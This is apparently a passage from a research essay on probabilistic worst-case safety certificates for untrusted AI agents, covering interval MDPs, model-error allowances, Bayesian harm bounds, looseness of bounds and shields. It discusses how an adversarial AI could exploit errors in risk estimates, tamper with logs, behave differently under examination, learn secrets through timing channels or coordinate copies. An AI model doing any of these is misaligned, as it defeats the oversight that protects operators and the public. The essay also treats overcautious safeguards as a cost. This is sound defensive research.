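The bound can fail if the model's probabilities are wrong, even if the model includes every action and labels every harm. The maximum over schedulers covers whatever the AI chooses, but the calculation treats the probabilities of the world's responses as exact. In the running example, suppose requests for access succeed 60% of the time instead of the modeled 50%, and the rest of the table is right. The worst-case probability over three steps is then 0.452 instead of 0.425, so the certificate at a threshold of 0.45 is false.

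### Ranges instead of single numbers

An analyst who is unsure of the transition probabilities can use an *interval MDP*, which gives each one a lower and an upper limit. The limits must allow at least one valid distribution, so for every action the lower limits add up to at most 1 and the upper limits to at least 1, as *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems* (2026) specifies. An interval MDP therefore represents a set of ordinary MDPs that differ only in their transition probabilities, and a certificate has to hold for all of them.

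Suppose rushing causes harm with probability between 0.2 and 0.25, a request succeeds with probability between 0.5 and 0.6, and acting causes harm with probability between 0.5 and 0.6. Backward induction still works, but in each round it must also choose, for every action, the probabilities within these ranges that make the average next value highest. To find them, it starts every next state at its lower limit, then assigns the remaining probability to the most dangerous states first, up to their upper limits. In the running example, the more dangerous result always gets its upper limit.

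| Steps left | work | rush | request access | V(normal) | V(elevated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.46 | 0.25 | 0.544 | 0.544 | 0.6 |

The three-step bound rises from 0.425 to 0.544. At a threshold of 0.45, the operator's certificate now covers one step instead of three.

This method is *robust value iteration*, which PRISM and Storm both implement, according to *Temporal Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026). A PRISM query must include "max" or "min" twice, first for the strategies and then for the probabilities, according to the PRISM manual page *Uncertain Models*. The query for a harm bound is `Pmaxmax=? [ F<=3 "harm" ]`, which gives 0.544.

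`Pmaxmin` gives 0.425, the result for the most harmful AI under the most favourable probabilities. Controller designers often want `Pmaxmin` because they are maximising the chance of a good outcome under the probabilities that make it least likely. An analyst who uses the same query to bound harm could certify a system that can exceed the threshold.

The calculation can use different probabilities at every step, so the bound also covers a probability that drifts within its range. But the calculation treats the ranges as independent, which can make the bound too high. Suppose that whenever administrators grant access more freely, they watch it more closely, so that the success rate of requests and the harm rate of acting always add up to 1.1. The two rates can't both be 0.6, and the true worst case is about 0.513. *Verification of Robust Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) notes that parametric models,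 whose probabilities are formulas in shared unknowns, can express such links.

### Where the ranges come from

Analysts can estimate ranges for the model's probabilities from trials. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin et al.) does this for the failure rates of software tools, using the Clopper–Pearson interval, a standard way to bound a failure rate from the number of failures observed. For example, if a tool never fails in 1,000 independent trials, its failure rate is below about 0.003 with 95% confidence.

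The resulting certificate also holds only with some confidence. As with sampled schedulers, each estimate needs more trials if the analyst wants to be confident in all of them at once. To be 95% confident that 1,000 ranges are all correct, the analyst needs about 3.3 times as many failure-free trials per range as for a single range.

A more serious problem is that the AI influences what happens after the trials. If half of employees' access requests succeed, we can infer little about the success rate of an AI that is better at persuasion. The range has to cover the success rate of the most persuasive request the AI could write. Solko-Breslin and colleagues face the same problem with attackers, and they assume that an attacker can't change how often a tool fails.

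### An allowance for model error

In a footnote, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a cruder correction that needs only an upper bound, ε, on the probability that the model is wrong at each step. If a policy provably meets a requirement over n steps in the model, it meets the requirement in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ, because the model is right at all n steps with at least that probability.

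If the requirement already allows some probability of harm, the two risks add up. To see this, run the same scheduler in the model and in the real system, and suppose that after any shared history the next states differ with probability at most ε. Until the first difference, both runs have the same history, so the scheduler makes the same choices in both. Harm in the real run then requires either harm in the model's run or a difference somewhere along the way:

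Pmax(real) ≤ Pmax(model) + 1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 10⁻⁵ and n = 1,000, the allowance is about 0.01. It grows almost in proportion to the horizon at first, and with the same ε it is practically 1 for a year of one-second steps.

Unlike ranges, the allowance covers outcomes that nobody listed, though not missing actions. But it does not use information about which probabilities are doubtful. The ranges in the running example change each probability by at most 0.1, so ε = 0.1 covers them. The three-step bound is then 0.425 + 0.271 = 0.696, compared with 0.544 from the ranges.

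A value as small as 10⁻⁵ is hard to justify. By the same statistics as before, supporting it with 95% confidence would take about 300,000 independent steps without a discrepancy. That may be feasible for software, but the test measures an average over the situations it happened to visit, and the formula needs a limit that holds in every situation. Suppose the model is exactly right in 99,999 situations and completely wrong in one. The average error is 10⁻⁵ for an AI that visits them all equally often, but an AI that heads for the bad one meets an error of 1. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026) likewise warns against inferring safety from predictive accuracy alone.

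A tiny ε is easiest to justify for a model of software that has been proved faithful to the code, where the remaining errors are things like hardware faults, whose rates can be measured. For a model of how people respond to an AI, an ε of 10⁻⁵ would be a guess.

Monitoring can help. The British programme that Ammann directs seeks tools that check, while a system runs, whether observations fit the mathematical model. An operator could use them to stop the AI at the first discrepancy, but the harmful event may be the first discrepancy they detect.

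### Bounds over many candidate models

Sometimes the whole model is in doubt, not just a few of its probabilities. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) considers a set of theories of the world, one of which is correct, but it is not known which. Averaging the theories' predictions does not give a guaranteed bound on the probability of harm, because the correct theory may be outnumbered by theories that predict less harm. The highest harm probability that any theory predicts is a safe bound, but a single theory that overestimates harm could then block every action.

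Their solution is to ignore theories that the data have made implausible. Each theory has a *prior*, its probability before any data, and a *posterior*, its probability given the data so far. The procedure ranks the theories from highest posterior to lowest, then adds each theory's posterior to those of all the theories ranked above it. It keeps the theory if its own posterior is at least a fraction α of that total. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any of the theories kept.

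Bengio and colleagues prove that if α is smaller than δ times the prior of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ the true theory is never dropped from the set, however much data arrives. They use the bound to accept or reject single actions, but it works equally well for Pmax, because as long as the true theory is in the set, its Pmax can't exceed the largest Pmax in the set.

For example, suppose there are three candidate models for the AI in the running example.

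| Model | Posterior | Pmax over three steps |
|---|---|---|
| original table | 0.90 | 0.425 |
| upper limits of the ranges | 0.09 | 0.544 |
| a much more dangerous world | 0.01 | 0.8 |

The weighted average of the last column is about 0.44, which would pass a threshold of 0.45. With α = 0.05, the procedure drops only the last model, and the bound is 0.544. With α = 0.005, it keeps all three, and the bound is 0.8.

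The theorem assumes that the true theory is on a countable list (one that may be infinite but can be numbered) and has a prior probability above zero. Nobody knows that prior probability, so nobody can confirm that α is small enough. If the true theory isn't on the list, the posterior may concentrate on theories that predict ordinary data well but give the wrong probability for a rare harm.

Bengio and colleagues prove a similar result for independent data from a fixed source. With enough data, the theory with the highest product of posterior and harm probability predicts a probability of harm at least as high as the true theory's. They don't show how much data is enough, and the result doesn't cover an AI that learns from its own actions, because its data isn't independent.

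A theory that predicts when harm happens and a theory that predicts when somebody records it also fit the data equally well until the recording fails. This is a problem if the AI can edit the logs. A small enough α probably keeps both theories in the set until then, so a system that counts tampering as harm could at least try to prevent the first instance of tampering.

Bengio and colleagues tested the method on a simulated slot machine with ten levers. The payouts depended on ten hidden bits, giving 1,024 theories, and the machine exploded if a payout was too high. With α close to 0, the safeguard rejected almost every lever, so there were few explosions and little reward. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected any, and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it did about as well as averaging over the theories. Each theory had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem gives a guarantee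 only if α is below about 0.001, but low values made the safeguard reject almost every lever. Bengio and colleagues list this overcaution as an open problem, along with the possibility that the AI proposing the actions might learn to exploit errors in the risk estimate.

### Uncertainties that go together

An analyst can get every individual probability right and still get the combined probability wrong by assuming the events are independent. In an example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues, an AI agent uses a tool to redact private data from file A, merges the result with file B and emails it to an outsider. File A contains private data with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction tool fails with probability 0.1.

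If these events are independent, private data leaks with probability 0.272. But the tool may fail only on files that contain private data, in which case A leaks with probability 0.1 instead of 0.09. If A and B also never leak on the same occasion, their probabilities add up to 0.3, the highest total that any correlation can give. An operator who blocks any action with a leak probability of 0.3 or more would let this email through if they assumed independence.

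Finding the exact worst case requires solving a linear program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints, whose size doubles with each additional fact. Solko-Breslin and colleagues replace it with a much smaller problem that tracks only pairs of facts, and they prove that its answer is never lower than the exact worst case.

The tests covered 197 sequences of shell commands and 377 recorded agent runs, excluding cases too large for the exact calculation. The input probabilities were random. A violation means that the exact worst-case probability is above the operator's threshold, not that anything leaked. The method missed no violations, which the proof already guarantees. The more informative result is that at least 98% of the actions it blocked were violations. The method took 0.2 to 0.3 seconds on average.

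A simulation that assumed independence and drew each probability at random from its range missed 30% to 40% of the violations in the shell commands, depending on the threshold. When it used the upper limits instead, it missed only 4% to 17%, so most of the misses came from sampling within the ranges rather than from ignoring correlations. Assuming independence can also be too pessimistic. When the files were known to be positively correlated, only 61% of the actions that the simulation blocked at the strictest threshold were violations.

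A bound that allows for every possible correlation becomes looser over long runs. If an agent merges 100 files, each with a 1% chance of containing private data, the worst-case probability that the result contains private data is 1, compared with 0.63 if the files are independent. Solko-Breslin and colleagues name this looseness as their method's main limitation.

The same mistake can go unnoticed in an MDP. Suppose an analyst measures how often requests for access succeed and, in a separate test with access already granted, how often acting causes harm. Both rates are 0.5, so the model multiplies them to get a 0.25 probability of harm. If careless administrators grant access and also fail to notice misuse, the true probability could be as high as 0.5. The probability range for each action therefore has to hold after every possible history, including the one that led to access.

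### Can a model of an open environment be good enough?

All these corrections require knowing something about how wrong the model can be. Critics of provable AI safety doubt that anyone can know this about the open world. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson argues that proofs apply to systems of symbols, and that models of the physical world are too rough to turn such proofs into guarantees. Engineers verified that the Perseverance rover's landing software was free of certain internal faults, but by Dickson's figures, about half of all Mars missions have failed, and software accounts for only about 20% of the risk.

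Dickson also argues that predicting whether a new virus is harmful would require simulating a human body for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. AI has since advanced faster than expected, so forecasts about what will remain infeasible in the near term deserve less weight. One commenter objects that the target is needlessly hard, since the actual proposals include narrower ones, such as a DNA synthesiser that provably can't make certain pathogens.

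But narrow requirements can be hard to prove too. In the discussion of the essay, another commenter asks how anyone could prove that a program's innocent-looking requests will never trigger an unknown bug in a database server somewhere on the internet. The program and the server are both software, so their behaviour is fully knowable in principle, but the proof would need a description of other people's machines. An AI agent with internet access raises the same difficulty.

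Steve Omohundro, one of the researchers Dickson criticises, replies that physicists already know the laws behind everyday events, and that engineers can design systems to be provably safe. A sceptic in the same discussion answers that engineers usually can't derive large-scale behaviour from those laws, so they overbuild to suppress the effects they can't model. This seems right, but engineers can overbuild a bridge if they know a limit on its load, even if they don't know the exact load. Similarly, an interval MDP requires only limits on the transition probabilities.

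Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that specifying correct behaviour through software, data and rules has theoretical as well as practical limits. One supporting result is that even simplified forms of "semantic self-verification" are NP-complete. This result matters less for a worst-case certificate, which doesn't require the AI to verify itself.

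Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. One of their three replies is that a model can include its own uncertainty, so that the guarantee weakens as the model becomes less reliable. Probability ranges and error allowances do this, but only if someone can put an upper limit on the size of the errors.

Another reply is that an AI capable of carrying out complicated dangerous plans would itself need a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, give this idea some mathematical support. They consider an agent that can pursue goals with up to n stages and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices between pairs of goals, an algorithm can recover every transition probability P with an error of at most

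√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

For n = 1,001 and δ = 0.1, this allows an error of up to about 0.019 in a probability of 0.2, which would be accurate enough for the running example. But for a true probability of one in 100,000, the allowed error is about 15 times the probability. Richens and colleagues point out that agents need not learn such rare transitions, but a certificate with a low threshold may depend on them.

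The theorem also assumes that every state is reachable from every other, so it doesn't cover environments where harm can be irreversible. The algorithm learns from the agent's own choices, so an AI that behaves differently under examination could cause it to learn a false model. An AI can also cause harm through carelessness, without having a good model. The reply is therefore strongest against the claim that accurate models are impossible in principle, but it doesn't show that an operator can obtain one.

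The remaining reply is that every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and a good answer to anyone who would rely on testing instead, but a weaker one to someone who concludes that the AI shouldn't be deployed or should have much less access.

The objection therefore applies to precise bounds for open environments, but not to bounds for systems that people have deliberately kept simple. Ammann's programme has cancelled a planned funding call for applications that combine software with physical systems, and now concentrates on cybersecurity. The stated reason is again the speed of AI progress, not a failure of modelling, but the change moves the work to where models are most reliable.

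Dalrymple and colleagues also allow one model to combine precise descriptions of engineered parts with much weaker descriptions of people and society. In the running example, suppose the operator trusts the numbers for rushing and requesting access but knows nothing about what an AI would do to the outside world once it had that access. The probability of harm from acting could then be anywhere from 0 to 1, and the three-step bound is 0.8.

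## When is a correct bound too loose to be useful?

The bound of 0.8 also covers an AI that only ever works, whose probability of causing harm is 0. The *looseness* of a bound is the distance between the worst case and the policy σ that the operator actually deploys:

Pmax(F≤k harm) − Prσ(F≤k harm).

With the original numbers and a horizon of three steps, Pmax is 0.425. The looseness is 0.425 for an AI that always works, 0.175 for one that requests access once and acts if the request succeeds, and 0 for the most harmful AI. An operator who hasn't examined the policy can't calculate the looseness, but it is at most Pmax − Pmin.

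A correct bound is too loose when the threshold lies between the policy's true probability of harm and Pmax, because the policy is then acceptable but the operator can't certify it. A loose bound can still be useful at other thresholds. At 0.45, for example, the operator can certify the harmless AI even though the looseness is 0.425.

The bound is loose for two reasons. It counts harm that the AI could cause but doesn't, and it counts harm that no AI could cause in the real system, because the model gives its schedulers powers that a real AI lacks.

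### Harm the AI could cause but doesn't

The simplest cause is an action that does harm directly. If the AI in the running example also has a command that deletes the production database, and the command works 99% of the time, Pmax is at least 0.99 for every horizon. Pmax stays that high even if the AI never used the command in a million test runs, because the analysis assigns no probabilities to the AI's choices. Most general-purpose agents have this problem, since a command line or a payment system can do serious harm in one step.

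The bound depends heavily on what happens after a failed attempt, because retries can turn a modest risk into a large one. In the running example, a failed rush ends the run in "off", so an AI that rushes gets one attempt and causes harm with probability 0.2, however long the horizon. If a failed rush returned to "normal" instead, the AI could keep rushing. Over three steps it would cause harm with probability 0.488, which exceeds the 0.45 limit, so the certificate would fail. Over ten steps the probability would be 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 0.89.

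Small risks also accumulate when no single action looks dangerous. If the worst action at every step has a 10⁻⁴ chance of causing harm, Pmax is 0.095 over 1,000 steps and 0.63 over 10,000. A careful AI whose usual actions each carry a risk of 10⁻⁶ would have only about a 0.01 chance of causing harm in 10,000 steps. But to certify 0.01 over the same 10,000 steps, the operator needs every available action to be that safe, including those the AI never takes.

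The operator may also have to assume a per-step failure probability of 10⁻⁴ for lack of data, since that is about the lowest upper limit that 30,000 failure-free trials can support with 95% confidence. The bound over 10,000 steps is then 0.63, even if the true risk is zero.

### Information the AI doesn't have

A computer sets a secret bit to 0 or 1 with equal probability, and an AI then tries to guess it. A correct guess counts as harm. If the AI can't see the bit, it guesses correctly half the time whatever its strategy, but Pmax is 1.

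The reason is that the bit is already part of the state when the AI guesses, and a scheduler may choose a different action in each state. It guesses 0 in the state where the bit is 0, and 1 in the state where the bit is 1. Backward induction finds the best guess for each value of the bit and then averages:

½ · max(1, 0) + ½ · max(0, 1) = 1.

An AI that can't see the bit has to make the same guess in both states, so the average comes first:

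max(½ · 1 + ½ · 0, ½ · 0 + ½ · 1) = ½.

This is the reverse of the AI that knows the seed of a coin toss. Here the schedulers have information the AI lacks, so the bound is safe but loose. Giro and D'Argenio use almost the same example in *Quantitative Model Checking Revisited*, where one man tosses a coin and hides it, and another guesses how it landed. They call a scheduler that can see the coin "almighty".

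Repeated guesses widen the gap between the bound and the true probability. *Verification of Partial-Information Probabilistic Systems Using Counterexample-Guided Refinements* (Giro and Rabe, 2012) describes a game in which a player must guess in every round whether its own coin matches a hidden one. The chance of guessing right ten rounds in a row is 1 in 1,024. A standard model checker finds a scheduler that never makes a mistake, so it returns a probability of 1.

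Larger secrets have the same effect. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* (2015) analyses a protocol in which the sender secretly picks a number from 1 to K, and the recipient can cheat by stopping at the right moment. In the basic version, the recipient succeeds in cheating with probability at most 1/K. A scheduler that could see the number would always know when to stop, so with K = 100 the ordinary bound would be 1 instead of 0.01.

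Hiding part of the state doesn't always matter, though. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026), a tutorial for the Storm model checker, uses a board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit in an orchard before a raven arrives. Players who can't see how much fruit is left do as well as those who can, because they can count what they have picked. If somebody secretly steals fruit before the game, the best chance of winning is 0.66574 for players who can see the trees and 0.65986 for those who can't.

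An analyst also needs evidence that the information assumed to be hidden is hidden. *Verification and Control of Partially Observable Probabilistic Real-Time Systems* models a device that passes messages between a low-security and a high-security network. The device adds random delays to acknowledgements so that their timing reveals little. Someone on the high-security side tries to signal a secret bit by making some delays longer. If the delays are the same for both values of the bit, the low-security side guesses it correctly with probability at most 0.5. Making the delays differ more, or sending more messages, raises that probability. An AI that can measure response times might learn a secret in the same way, even if it has no permission to read it.

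### Agents that can't communicate

An MDP with several agents has only one scheduler, which chooses every agent's actions with full information. Suppose agent A receives a random code from 1 to 10, and agent B causes harm if it enters the same code. If the agents can't communicate, B succeeds with probability 0.1, but Pmax is 1 because the scheduler can use A's code to choose B's entry.

Giro and D'Argenio study *distributed schedulers*, which consist of a separate local scheduler for each component. Each local scheduler sees only its own component's part of the history. If σ₁ and σ₂ are the local schedulers for two agents, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the parts of the history ρ that they can see, the agents choose actions a and b with probability

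σ₁(ρ₁)(a) · σ₂(ρ₂)(b).

A's code doesn't appear in ρ₂, so B's choice can't depend on it.

Agents can coordinate without communicating if they follow a plan fixed in advance. Suppose harm requires two agents to attack the same server, out of ten, at the same step. Both local schedulers can choose server 1 at step 5, so the worst-case probability of harm is 1 even for distributed schedulers. Copies of the same model might arrive at such a plan without exchanging a message. A lack of communication lowers the worst case only when the harm depends on something that one agent learns and another doesn't.

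Giro and Rabe measured how loose the bound was in several systems. They repeatedly changed each model to exclude schedulers that used unavailable information, and in the cases below they found the exact worst case.

| System | Event | All schedulers | Distributed schedulers |
|---|---|---|---|
| anonymous messaging, 3 members | an attacker identifies the sender | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| anonymous messaging, 4 members | an attacker identifies the sender | 1.00 | 0.30 |
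| a server with two anonymous clients | one client gets 7 more services than the other within the first 20 | 1.00 | 0.23 |
| 3 prisoners, 4 steps | the prisoners lose | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| 4 prisoners, 4 steps | the prisoners lose | 0.09 | 0.05 |

The prisoners enter a room one at a time, at random, and can communicate only by switching a light bulb on or off. They lose if one of them wrongly announces that everybody has visited the room. Like a worst-case certificate, this example has a deadline. Its bounds are 1.5 to 2 times too high. For the messaging system, the ordinary bound is uninformative.

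Model checkers use the looser bound because the exact one is hard to compute. Giro and D'Argenio prove that, without a deadline, no algorithm can compute the maximum probability over distributed schedulers, or even approximate it to within a given error. Their proof uses *probabilistic finite automata*, machines that read a sequence of symbols and change state at random. An earlier result shows that no algorithm can approximate the highest probability with which such a machine accepts a sequence. Choosing the symbols in advance is like scheduling a component that can't see the machine's state.

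With a deadline, there are finitely many deterministic distributed schedulers, so a program could in principle try them all. But Giro and Rabe note that N rounds of their guessing game involve 2 to the power 2ᴺ schedulers, or about 4.3 billion for five rounds. Their method took about 50 minutes on the three prisoners and expanded the model from 712 states to nearly 2.4 million. *Time-Bounded Reachability in Distributed Input/Output Interactive Probabilistic Chains* (Calin, Crouzen and colleagues, 2010) gives an algorithm for problems with a deadline that turns the schedulers' decisions into unknown parameters.

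### An environment that helps the AI

Some open choices in a model aren't made by the AI. Forejt and colleagues give the example of the order in which parallel processes take their steps. A single scheduler resolves these choices together with the AI's, so in the worst case the environment does whatever makes harm most likely.

In the running example, the analyst could replace the 50% success rate of access requests with an administrator who chooses whether to grant each one. In the worst case, the administrator grants every request, and the three-step bound rises from 0.425 to 0.5. An administrator trying to prevent harm would refuse every request, and the AI's most harmful option would then be to rush, with a 0.2 probability of harm. Calculating the 0.2 figure requires a *stochastic game*, a model like an MDP but with two players who can have opposite aims.

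Uncertain probabilities can have a similar effect. In the Storm tutorial's orchard game, the players can win with probability 0.6314 if the die is fair. The tutorial then lets the probability of each face vary between 5/36 and 7/36 instead of fixing it at 1/6. The best achievable probability of winning becomes 0.7961 if the face probabilities are chosen to help the players and 0.4315 if they are chosen to hurt them.

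Treating the environment as the AI's ally is reasonable if the AI can influence it. The administrator may be open to persuasion, or may be another AI with the same aims. The assumption is much less plausible for network delays, which have no connection to the AI's plans. But the analyst can't use the other extreme, 0.2, because an administrator who isn't trying to prevent harm may grant a dangerous request by accident.

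### A model that merges too much

The last cause is a coarse *abstraction*, meaning a model that merges real states with very different risks. Suppose the state "normal" stands for work on any of 50 computer systems, and rushing causes harm with probability 0.2 on one fragile system and 0.001 on each of the other 49. If the AI receives a system at random and rushes once, the probability of harm is about 0.005. A model with a single state for all 50 has to use 0.2 to be safe, about 40 times as high. Using the average would be unsafe if the AI could tell the systems apart.

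*Probabilistic Abstractions with Arbitrary Domains* (Esparza and Gaiser, 2011) shows how inaccurate a coarse model can be. In its example, a program tries to receive 100 packets over a connection that breaks with probability 0.01 at each attempt. If the connection breaks before any packet has arrived, the environment decides whether the program fails or starts again. If the environment chooses failure, the program fails whenever the connection breaks at the first attempt, so the highest possible probability of failure is 0.01.

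The coarse abstraction soon loses track of how many packets have arrived. In this model, the program can keep receiving packets until the connection breaks, which is certain to happen eventually, and then fail as if none had arrived. The upper bound on the failure probability is therefore 1. Keeping the exact count slightly longer lowers the bound to 0.01.

Esparza and Gaiser also compute a lower bound on the same maximum, by making the choices that the abstraction introduced work against the environment. For the coarse model the lower bound is 0.01, so the true maximum could be anywhere from 0.01 to 1. A gap this wide means the abstraction may be making the upper bound loose. If the two bounds are close together, a finer abstraction won't help much.

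Some merging of states is unavoidable in large systems. In *Property-driven Causal Abstractions for Markov Decision Processes*, Schmidt, Weininger and colleagues (2026) use a model of an electric taxi that has 93 states on a 3 × 3 grid and about ten million on a 100 × 100 grid. They warn that a common way of merging states can leave a model that is still too large to solve or "too coarse to be informative". Their own method merges states that meet or violate a requirement for the same reasons. On many of their test models, it produces a much smaller model that still yields nearly optimal policies. This is useful for designing a controller, but some of their abstractions average the probabilities of the merged states, which would not give a safe bound on harm.

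### A policy for treating sepsis

*Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (Gross, 2026) calculates both the range of possible outcomes and the result for one trained policy for treating sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It uses a public benchmark model that other researchers built from the records of about 17,000 intensive-care patients. The model has 717 states and 25 actions, each combining one of five dose levels of intravenous fluids with one of five dose levels of drugs that raise blood pressure.

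Over all policies, the probability of survival ranges from 0.633 to 0.8751. These results have no deadline, so they count survival however many steps it takes. If every episode ends in either survival or death, the probability of death ranges from 0.1249 to 0.367. (If some policy could prolong an episode for ever, 0.367 would still be a valid upper bound on death, but perhaps no policy would reach it.)

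The trained policy has a survival probability of 0.8751 and a death probability of 0.1249, so the bound is loose by about 0.242. A hospital with a maximum acceptable death probability of 0.15 couldn't certify this policy from the bound, even though no policy in the model has a lower death probability.

The model allows all 25 treatments in every state, so the worst policy can give each patient whichever treatment is most likely to lead to death. But part of the danger is unavoidable. For example, the probability that a patient reaches a state with both severe organ dysfunction and high lactate, a sign of metabolic distress, is between 0.2047 and 0.4145 under every policy.

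The trained policy's perfect score is weak evidence of how close ordinary training would come to the optimum. Gross first trained the network to copy the optimal scheduler that the model checker had found, and during further training a shield replaced every suboptimal action with an optimal one. The benchmark also groups similar patients and estimates its probabilities from records made between 2001 and 2012, so 0.367 is a bound for the model and may not hold for real patients.

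### Is the pessimism justified?

The argument for assuming the worst is that an unverified policy may be adversarial, and an adversarial policy's test record shows little about which dangerous actions it will eventually take. A hostile policy with a doctor's control over treatment could act as the worst sepsis policy does, even though it would be absurd to expect that of a doctor.

A policy can behave unexpectedly without being hostile. In 93.4% of states, the input that most influenced Gross's trained policy was the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Gross warns that this reliance on recent fluid may not carry over to patients outside the model. If it led the policy to choose badly for some of them, the worst-case bound would still hold, provided that those patients responded to treatment as the model predicts.

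Giro and Rabe, however, describe the bound over all schedulers as "overly pessimistic". Their objection concerns what the components can know, so an analyst can accept it and still distrust the AI. A hostile AI that can't see the secret bit still guesses it correctly only half the time, and its hostility doesn't make a coarse model accurate. Looseness that comes from giving the AI information it really lacks protects nobody, so an analyst should remove it where possible.

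Counting dangerous actions, retries and accumulated risks is justified when the AI is untrusted, since a hostile AI could use all of them. The objection is that the bound rejects useful systems. It is the same for the best sepsis policy and the worst, so a developer cannot improve it by making the policy safer. Rejecting a system can also lead to deaths if the treatment patients receive instead is worse.

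A compromise is to weight the worst case by the probability that the policy is adversarial. If that probability is 1%, and the sepsis policy otherwise performs as Gross calculated, the overall probability of death is at most 0.01 × 0.367 + 0.99 × 0.1249, or about 0.127. This is below the hospital's threshold of 0.15, but nobody knows how to verify the 1%. The average also doesn't show that copies of a policy fail together, so if 1,000 hospitals use the same policy and it is adversarial, it is adversarial in all of them.

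The worst case is the right standard when one failure would be catastrophic or when many copies could fail at once. It is probably too strict for a single system whose possible harm is limited and comparable to that of existing practice. For such a system, evidence about the policy itself should count.

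## How can the bound be tightened without trusting the policy?

Every way of tightening the bound shrinks the set of schedulers. If the AI's policy belongs to a smaller set, the supremum of Prσ(F≤k harm) over that set still bounds the policy's probability of causing harm, and is never higher than the supremum over all schedulers. But the certificate covers only the policies in that set, so the operator needs evidence that the AI's policy is one of them.

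The evidence used to tighten the bound often concerns something outside the AI. If a permission system blocks a command, no policy can use that command, and an engineer can check the permission system without knowing anything about the AI. Assuming something about the AI itself, such as that it rarely departs from safe work, could also tighten the bound, but it would bring back some of the trust that a worst-case certificate is meant to avoid.

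### Removing and rationing actions

The simplest restriction is to remove an action. Without "request access", the AI in the running example can never reach "elevated". The most harmful thing it can do is rush, so Pmax is 0.2 at every horizon.

The operator can also limit how often the AI takes an action. Suppose a counter outside the AI allows one request per run, and the model's state records whether the AI has used its request. The worst scheduler requests access, acts if the request succeeds and rushes if it fails, which causes harm with probability 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.35. This is the bound for every horizon of two steps or more. Without the limit, the bound rises towards 0.5 as the horizon grows.

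With m requests per run, the bound never exceeds 0.5 − 0.3·2^−m, however long the horizon.

| Requests allowed | Highest bound at any horizon | Chance of getting access if the AI uses them all |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.35 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.425 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.4625 | 0.875 |
| unlimited | 0.5 | 1 |

At a threshold of 0.45, the operator could previously certify only three steps. With two requests per run, the operator can certify any horizon at the same threshold, even an infinite one. But an honest AI that needs access for its task then fails to get it in a quarter of runs.

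### How a shield judges an action

A shield can allow an action in some states and block it in others. The shield that Gross used for the sepsis policy, for example, replaces any action that isn't on a list of safe actions for the current state. With such a shield, the policy and the shield together act as a scheduler that takes only allowed actions.

To draw up the list, the shield needs a measure of how much harm could follow each action, which depends on what the AI does next. Pmin is the value if the AI is as careful as possible afterwards, and Pmax is the value if it is as harmful as possible.

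*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues, 2018) describes an influential early design based on Pmin, the lowest probability of a violation that remains achievable after each action. The shield allows an action if δ times its Pmin is at most the Pmin of the safest available action. With δ = 0.5, for example, an action may be up to twice as risky as the safest one.

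One test of the shield used a program learning to play Pac-Man. The shield looked ten steps ahead and treated the ghosts' movements as fixed probabilities learned from observation. In a small maze with one ghost, the program won 84% of its training games with the shield and 4% without it. In the largest maze, with four ghosts, the shield raised the program's average score, but the program never won with or without it. Looking ten steps ahead was not enough to stop the ghosts from surrounding the program.

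The shield helped a program that was trying to win, but it doesn't limit the total risk of harm from a hostile one. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example with one unavoidable 10% risk and two optional ones. Taking one optional risk raises the probability of harm from 0.1 to 0.19, which is less than double, so a shield with δ = 0.5 allows it. The shield also allows the second optional risk, because it doesn't count risks already taken. An AI that takes both causes harm with probability 0.271.

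In the running example, the same shield is as strict as possible. The safest action always has a risk of 0, so the shield blocks both rushing and acting for any δ above 0. The bound falls to 0, but the AI can no longer use any access it obtains.

Jansen and colleagues also mention a stricter design that uses Pmax and blocks every action after which the worst case exceeds a limit. This does give a guarantee, but it may leave the AI with no allowed actions. In the running example, with three steps and a limit of 0.1, even working is blocked, because the AI could still cause harm with probability 0.35 over the remaining two steps. The calculation doesn't account for the shield blocking those later actions.

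Heck and colleagues soften this with a *pessimistic shield*, which keeps a running total of how much safer the AI has been than the worst scheduler. With a threshold of 0.4 over three steps, the worst case of 0.425 is 0.025 too high. If the AI works on the first step, the worst case falls to 0.35, below the threshold, so the shield doesn't intervene for the rest of the run. If the AI starts by requesting access, it has been no safer than the worst scheduler, so the shield makes it release the access if the request succeeds. In experiments, however, pessimistic shields were no more permissive than shields that block every avoidable risk.

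### Why no shield is perfect

Heck and colleagues prove that, for any threshold strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can in general both stop every unsafe policy and never interfere with a safe one.

Their argument requires only a coin toss that sends the AI to room A or room B, each of which has a button that causes harm. If the threshold for the probability of harm is 0.5, a policy that presses the button in only one of the rooms meets it, but a policy that presses the button in both always causes harm. To decide whether to block the AI from pressing the button in room A, the shield would need information about what the AI would have done in room B, which the current run doesn't provide.

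The shield's designer therefore has to choose which safe policies to block. The shield could allow the button only in room A, allow it only in room B, or let each press through with probability one half. Each option meets the threshold but blocks some policy that also meets it. Avoiding this loss would require knowledge of the policy.

### A budget for risk

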